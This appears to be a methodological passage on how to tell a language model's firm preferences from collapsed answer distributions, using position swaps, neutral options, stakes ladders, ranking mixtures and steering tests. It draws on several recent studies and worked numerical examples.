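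If the model answers with a single letter and the interface returns token probabilities, a temperature sweep is hardly worth running, because one set of probabilities gives the choice rate at every temperature. Sweeps are more useful when the model reasons before answering, because the result can't be calculated in advance. In pairs that aren't saturated, a slope well below the ratio of the temperatures would suggest that much of the variation comes from which arguments the model writes, and that lowering the temperature concentrates those arguments more slowly than it concentrates a single-letter answer.

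## Tests that separate a firm preference from a collapsed distribution

Temperature affects only how the software samples an answer, so when a model gives the same answer every time, researchers have to change the question to find out whether the answer reflects a firm preference or a collapsed distribution. They can swap the options, offer a neutral answer, raise or lower the stakes, add related comparisons, or tell the model to take the other side.

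A preference is firm if the content of the options decides the answer and only a large change in that content would reverse it. A distribution has collapsed if training has moved nearly all the probability onto one answer even though the options differ only slightly, or only in something irrelevant such as their position. Both can produce 100 identical answers, but they usually lead to different results when the question changes.

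### The case for firm preferences

The best evidence for firm preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that a single ranking fits most of a large model's choices, with cycles in fewer than 1% of triples. Larger models also answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison. Trhlik and colleagues' results also suggest firm preferences, since rewording their questions hardly changed Llama's country rankings.

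Mazeika and colleagues also report that models form internal representations of utility, which they describe as structures the models use to rank outcomes and make choices. Unlike counting letters, this kind of evidence can rule out a mere habit of answering A. If a program can predict an outcome's place in the ranking from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes the description, then the ranking must depend on the description.

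These findings rule out the crudest form of collapse, in which training fixed an arbitrary letter for each pair. They don't show how large the differences in value are, because post-training can turn tiny differences into unanimous answers. The ranking might also reflect something other than value, such as a habit like GPT-4o's of picking 42. A program might well be able to predict that kind of habit from the activations too.

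### Swapping order and labels

When the two options swap places, the model should choose the same outcome if content decides its answer, or the same letter if position does. Researchers usually pool the two orders, which hides part of this difference.

Suppose the content of the options favours outcome $x$ by $c$ nats, and position adds $b$ nats to whichever outcome the prompt lists as A. The log-odds of choosing $x$ are then $c+b$ when it is listed as A and $c-b$ when it is listed as B. The table gives the expected number of times the model chooses $x$ in 100 calls with each order at temperature 1.

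| Content gap c | Position bias b | x listed as A | x listed as B | Pooled share for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99% |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 73 | 73 | 73% |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 51% |
| 0 | 5 | 99 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

With a content gap of 1 and a bias of 5, the model answers A in 198 of 200 calls. Each call is almost deterministic, but the pooled share is 51%, which looks like indifference. Without the bias, the same content gap would give 73%. A content gap of 5 with a bias of 5 gives a pooled share of 75%, so pooling makes it look like a gap of 1 with no bias.

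A constant "A" in both orders shows only that the position bias is larger than the content gap, though Mazeika and colleagues read it as a sign of indifference. If the bias were 8 nats and the content gap 4, the model would answer "A" nearly every time in both orders, yet without the bias it would choose $x$ 98% of the time. With access to token probabilities, researchers can recover the content gap by averaging the log-odds of $x$ over the two orders, as long as the bias adds the same amount to "A" in each. They can't do this from answer counts if the model gives the same answer in every sample for either order.

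If option A is always listed first, swapping the outcomes between the two slots doesn't show whether the model favours the first position or the letter A. A researcher can separate these by listing option B above option A in half the calls. Combined with the swap, this gives four arrangements.

Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options can change a model's moral ranking considerably. Models ranked physical harm among the two worst violations in 28 of the 36 sets of moral choices that fitted a single ranking. But for Grok 4.1 Fast at one level of severity, reversing the order moved physical harm from worst of seven violations to sixth worst. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same ranking (or the same cycles) in both orders at three of the six levels of severity. DeepSeek V3.2 did so at one level, and the other three models did so at none.

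GPT-5.2 also made the most one-sided choices, as expected if large content gaps outweigh a modest bias. But a choice that stays the same after a swap doesn't show that the content gap was large before post-training. If post-training multiplied the content gap and the bias by the same factor, whichever was larger would stay larger, and each swap would give the same result as before.

### Offering "equal" or "depends"

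A forced choice compares the two options only with each other. Suppose a model's logit for $x$ is 14 nats above its logit for $y$ but 3 nats below its logit for "equal." It chooses $x$ almost every time when it has to pick $x$ or $y$, but answers "equal" 95% of the time when it can. A model that firmly prefers $x$ should still choose it when a neutral answer is available, whereas one that chooses $x$ only because it has to pick an option should mostly switch to the neutral answer.

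In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values it puts first, and revealed preferences by having it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. They ran each test in two versions, one that required the model to choose one of the two options and one that also let it answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They used deterministic decoding for all the answers.

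When models could decline to rank two values, they declined in 48.2% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the model. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends". In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 usually still picked a side, but the Mistral-3-8B models gave a neutral answer nearly every time. Many of the forced answers evidently came from models that would have declined to choose if allowed.

Mahajan and colleagues then left out the neutral answers, ranked the values by how often each one won, and compared this ranking with the one from the forced dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in its stated preferences to about 0.7 when it could answer neutrally. With only 16 values, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so only the ranking that allowed neutral answers was clearly linked to the model's choices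 in the dilemmas. This suggests that the comparisons on which a model takes a side voluntarily reflect something stable, and that forcing a choice on the others adds noise.

When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell close to zero or below it for many models. This is weaker evidence that the models had no preferences, because so few dilemmas still had a winner that the second ranking was based on very little data. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in that case.

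A neutral answer can also come from a collapsed distribution. Post-training often rewards caution on contested questions, so a model may answer "Depends" by habit, just as another model may answer A. Under deterministic decoding, a model will also answer "Depends" even if that answer's log-probability is only 0.01 nats higher than the next one's. The test therefore needs control questions. If a model answers "Depends" when choosing between $10 and $10,000, it has a general habit of doing so, and the same answer to a harder question is weak evidence about its preference there. If it picks a side between two identical options, it has a habit of choosing even when there is nothing to prefer.

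### Changing the amount at stake

If a model firmly prefers a kayak to a bicycle, it should also choose a better kayak, and switch to the bicycle only when the kayak is much worse. If training has exaggerated a slight preference, a scratch on the kayak might reverse all 100 answers. If the model is just repeating a habit, it might still choose the kayak after the prompt says the kayak can't float.

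Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a large test of this kind. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time, to make a ladder of seven steps. They kept the 100 ladders that passed an audit and compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements. Each comparison used 20 calls at temperature 0, ten in each order, for a total of about 420,000 calls per model.

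Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve passes the test, which the paper calls strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of its 3,000 curves without reasoning and 58.6% with reasoning. When it compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one about 99% of the time in both modes.

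Those figures imply many cycles. If the statement $y$ loses to step 4 but beats step 5, and the model prefers step 5 to step 4, the three form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles because most of their outcomes were far apart, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. A curve fails if it dips at any of six steps, so dips are less common than the pass rates suggest. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 58.6% would correspond to dips at 8.5% of steps, and 41.3% to dips at 13.7%.

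#### Curves that cannot fail

A curve passes the strict monotonicity test if its win rate never falls, so a flat curve passes at any height. The curve is flat at 100% if a model chooses the ladder's outcome in every call at all seven steps, and flat at 0% if it never does. A model that always answers A also has a flat curve, because pooling the two option orders gives it 50% at every step. It would score 100% on strict monotonicity even though its answers don't depend on the content of the options.

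Ajayi and colleagues keep flat curves in the score and don't report how many there are, though they describe the average curves of Opus 4.6 as "notably flat". In a separate prediction test, they excluded three combinations of model and ladder because the held-out answers didn't vary.

They report a second measure, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which flat curves can't pass because it checks for a statistically significant rise across the steps. Comparing the two measures gives a lower limit on the size of the problem.

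| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Significant rise, without reasoning | Significant rise, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

With reasoning, Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of all 16 configurations, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly. At least 22.1% of its curves therefore passed without showing a clear response to the stakes. In all four models, reasoning raised the pass rate and reduced the number of significant rises. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent, but part of the higher pass rate could come from answers becoming so one-sided that the curves went flat. The share of flat curves would show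 how much.

The significance test also has a weakness, because it counts ten repeats of a prompt as ten trials even though the answers are usually identical at temperature 0 without reasoning. For example, a curve that stays at 50% for six steps and reaches 100% at the seventh contains only 14 distinct answers if the repeats are identical. Counting these as 140 answers gives a p-value of about 0.005, while counting them as 14 gives about 0.2. The counts in the column of significant rises are therefore probably too high, which would make the number of uninformative passes even larger.

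Temperature 0 can also make a model fail too easily. Suppose the logit gap moves from 0.1 to −0.1 and back to 0.1 over three steps, with no position bias. The win rate at temperature 1 would go from 52% to 48% and back. At temperature 0 it would go from 100% to 0% and back, which makes the model look very inconsistent. The strict test therefore misses saturated pairs and exaggerates small changes in near-ties.

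This may also explain why GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model, passed on 10.1% of its curves even though 87.4% of them rose significantly. The researchers scored it from its token probabilities, and if those values entered the curves directly, even the smallest dip would count as a failure. A dip in a chat model's curve would not show up unless it changed one of the model's letter answers. The comparison with chat models is therefore poor evidence that post-training creates coherent preferences.

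Some dips may come from flaws in the ladders. In the audit, GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 candidate ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ones unless another check removed them. They also found that models had the lowest pass rates on religion and personal freedom, and suggest this is because models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. Those categories contain only one and three ladders, respectively, so more data are needed to support this explanation.

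A better use of a ladder is to find the step at which the model switches. Like a trade-off ratio, that step does not change when the answers become sharper. If the model never switches, the researcher needs a longer ladder.

### Looking for several rankings behind one average

Sometimes a change of wording or a higher temperature turns a unanimous answer into a 70–30 split in favor of $x$. A weak preference for $x$ could produce that split, but so could two firm rankings that order the pair in opposite ways.

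We can distinguish these explanations by comparing several related pairs, but not from one pair alone. Suppose four outcomes are evenly spaced and the model's choices between neighbours split 70–30. If the choices come from one ranking with logistic noise, the split should become more one-sided as the outcomes get further apart. If the model follows a firm ranking in 70% of calls and its exact reverse in 30%, every pair will split 70–30.

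| Comparison | One noisy ranking | Two opposite firm rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 70% | 70% |
| Two places apart | 84% | 70% |
| Three places apart | 93% | 70% |

Improving the favoured option in small steps also distinguishes a weak preference from a mixture of firm rankings. With a weak preference, the option's share of choices should rise gradually towards 100%, but with a mixture it would stay near 70% until the improvement was large enough to reverse the minority ranking.

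Chawla and colleagues rejected a single noisy ranking as an explanation for the preferences of their seven open models, then looked for such mixtures. The violations that led them to reject it remained when they analysed each wording and each presentation order separately, so pooling prompts hadn't created them.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, the statistical model draws one ranking at random and applies it with some noise. They report the effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight. On the moral dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for human answers to the same dilemmas. The largest group of human answers (59%) protected children and pregnant women, and another 26% protected doctors, executives and people obeying the law. Gemma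 4's single ranking resembled the larger group's.

To check whether the extra rankings were only fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held back some pairs and predicted them. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and on a factual task about the half-lives of isotopes. On city populations, the gains were small or absent, even though the fit gave 4.86 rankings for OLMo 3 7B. A high number of rankings is therefore weak evidence by itself. In tests on simulated data, the method also became less reliable at five rankings, close to the highest estimates.

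The factual tasks show that separate rankings needn't represent separate values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 American cities by size, it placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. The rankings differ on a question of fact, so the difference isn't evidence of conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and something similar could explain a split between two outcomes that the model only partly understands.

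The failure of a single ranking also doesn't prove that there are several. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit settled on one ranking even though the earlier test had rejected a single ranking, so something else must have caused the violations. The labels are one possible cause. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair and uses them in every call about that pair. If each letter also stays with its item when the order changes, a bias towards certain letters would favour the same item in every call, and controls for wording and order wouldn't remove it.

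#### A stricter test on token probabilities

Wasson and colleagues tested their token probabilities directly for mixtures. They had 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity level and presentation order. Each set covered all 21 pairs of the seven moral principles.

| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer in every pair | 36 of 60 |
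| One ranking predicts every answer with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 accounts for six of the eight sets that met the 90% condition, so decisive answers throughout a set came mostly from that model. DeepSeek's choices fitted one ranking in nine of its twelve sets, but none of those nine met the condition.

The mixture condition allows any number of rankings with any weights. For three options, it requires

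$$P(x\succ y)+P(y\succ z)-P(x\succ z)\le 1$$

along with the same inequality for every other ordering of the three. With seven options, there are further conditions. A noisy ranking of the kind that Chawla and colleagues used is itself a mixture of strict rankings, and so is a coin flip. In the 47 sets that failed, no version of their statistical model could therefore reproduce the probabilities exactly, however many rankings it had.

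The two studies are still compatible. Chawla and colleagues claim that several rankings predict choices better than one, which can be true even if the predictions are slightly wrong everywhere. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, so a small violation in one triple was enough to fail a set. They also switched off reasoning, while several models in the other study reasoned before answering, and different lines of reasoning could well produce different rankings. But the result from Wasson and colleagues means researchers shouldn't assume that every 70–30 split comes from a mixture of firm preferences.

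Averaging can make the mixture condition too easy to meet. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, the averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among them, although none of its twelve individual sets had fitted a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

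This can happen when a model always chooses the first-listed option. Suppose the prompts list $x$ before $y$, $y$ before $z$, and $z$ before $x$. The three probabilities in the inequality are then 1, 1 and 0, so the left side is 2 and the condition fails. Reversing every prompt produces the opposite cycle, which also fails the condition. Averaged over both orders, every probability is 0.5, so the left side is 0.5 and the condition holds. *Utility Engineering* also averages choices over both orders and finds that a single ranking fits them well. This result would be more convincing if the same ranking fitted each order separately.

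### Telling the model to take the other side

A model may always recommend the individualist option in a family dispute when the prompt is neutral. Counting those answers can't show whether the model could still argue for the collectivist option when a user wants it, or whether training has left it unable to.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, separated these possibilities by training models to be one-sided. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that represent opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, making twelve runs, and tested the copies on new questions during training. They did this with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on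 GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama.

Under supervised fine-tuning, the models came to choose the trained side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The researchers call this default collapse.

The researchers then described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it, even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. The original models could usually follow either side. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the instruction named. Weakening the KL penalty had the same effect in RLHF and DPO. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to argue for the other side lasted longer but eventually declined too.

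The failures could have been refusals, so Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which answer expressed a given principle. On most questions where a model couldn't follow an instruction, it also couldn't identify the matching answer. The researchers then trained the final Llama models on these identification questions alone. Both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, but the models mostly kept their one-sided default. The researchers acknowledge that the identification questions were worded similarly to the instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice with similar prompts.

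A model can therefore have a unanimous default whether or not it can still produce the alternative. If it can't tell which option is the collectivist one, its constant answer can hardly result from weighing individualism against collectivism. The ability to switch on request is little evidence of how strong a preference is, since someone who strongly prefers tea and someone who barely minds can both order coffee for a friend. These experiments used deliberately one-sided training, so they show what such training can do, but not how often commercial models have lost an alternative.

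A reason, such as the news that the kayak leaks, is a better test than an instruction of whether the answer depends on content, because an instruction names the answer the user wants, while a reason leaves the choice to the model. A worked example for an unrelated question tests whether the answer depends on format. If an example ending in B is enough to reverse 100 answers of A, those answers depended on the format. Dierking and colleagues used only instructions, so their results don't show how a collapsed model responds to reasons or examples.

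Mahajan and colleagues tried a related form of steering by putting each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its prompt and repeating the dilemmas. A model with firm values should follow its ranking at least as closely after this reminder. A few small models did, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models. Long lists of values may be hard to apply, but the result does not support the idea that the stated rankings determine the models' choices.

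### One pair and 100 answers of A

Suppose a model has to choose between a kayak, listed as A, and a bicycle, listed as B. It answers A in 100 of 100 calls at temperature 1, with top-p and min-p turned off. On its own, that puts the logit gap for this prompt above about 3.3 nats. The tests can then follow in this order:

1. Run 100 calls with each of the other three arrangements of position and label. If the answer stays with the letter or the position, stop, because the count says almost nothing about kayaks.
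2. If the kayak wins in all four arrangements, reword the question and add "equal" and "depends" as options. Include one pair of identical options and one pair with an obvious answer as controls.
3. Make the kayak worse in small steps, then make the bicycle better, until the model switches. Use both orders at every step and report them separately.
4. If any of these changes produces mixed answers, compare outcomes that are further apart, and check whether the split widens or stays where it was.
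5. Tell the model to choose for someone who loves cycling, and ask it separately which option would suit that person.

If the model keeps choosing the kayak after the neutral options are added, and stops only when the kayak has a hole in it, a firm preference is the better explanation. If it switches to the bicycle as soon as the kayak has a scratch, the 100 answers probably came from a slight preference that training or format had amplified. If it still chooses a kayak that can't float, it is probably responding to the word "kayak".

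Several results would remain ambiguous. A model that answers "depends" to everything, including the controls, is habitually cautious and could have a strong preference or none. If a model switches after a small step, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the step matters to it. Using money for the steps helps, but it measures the preference for the kayak only in dollars, which the model may care little about.

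A model that never switches its choice is even harder to interpret. It may put one consideration above all others, as many people would when choosing between a life and a sum of money, or its developers may have trained it to give a fixed answer. Swapping the options or rewording the question can't distinguish these explanations, because the model's choice would stay the same in either case.

The tests can also miss a second ranking. After 100 identical answers, a ranking that favours the bicycle could still determine the answer in up to 3.6% of calls. The model could also have several rankings that all put the kayak above the bicycle but disagree about nearly everything else, and repeating this one comparison would never reveal them.
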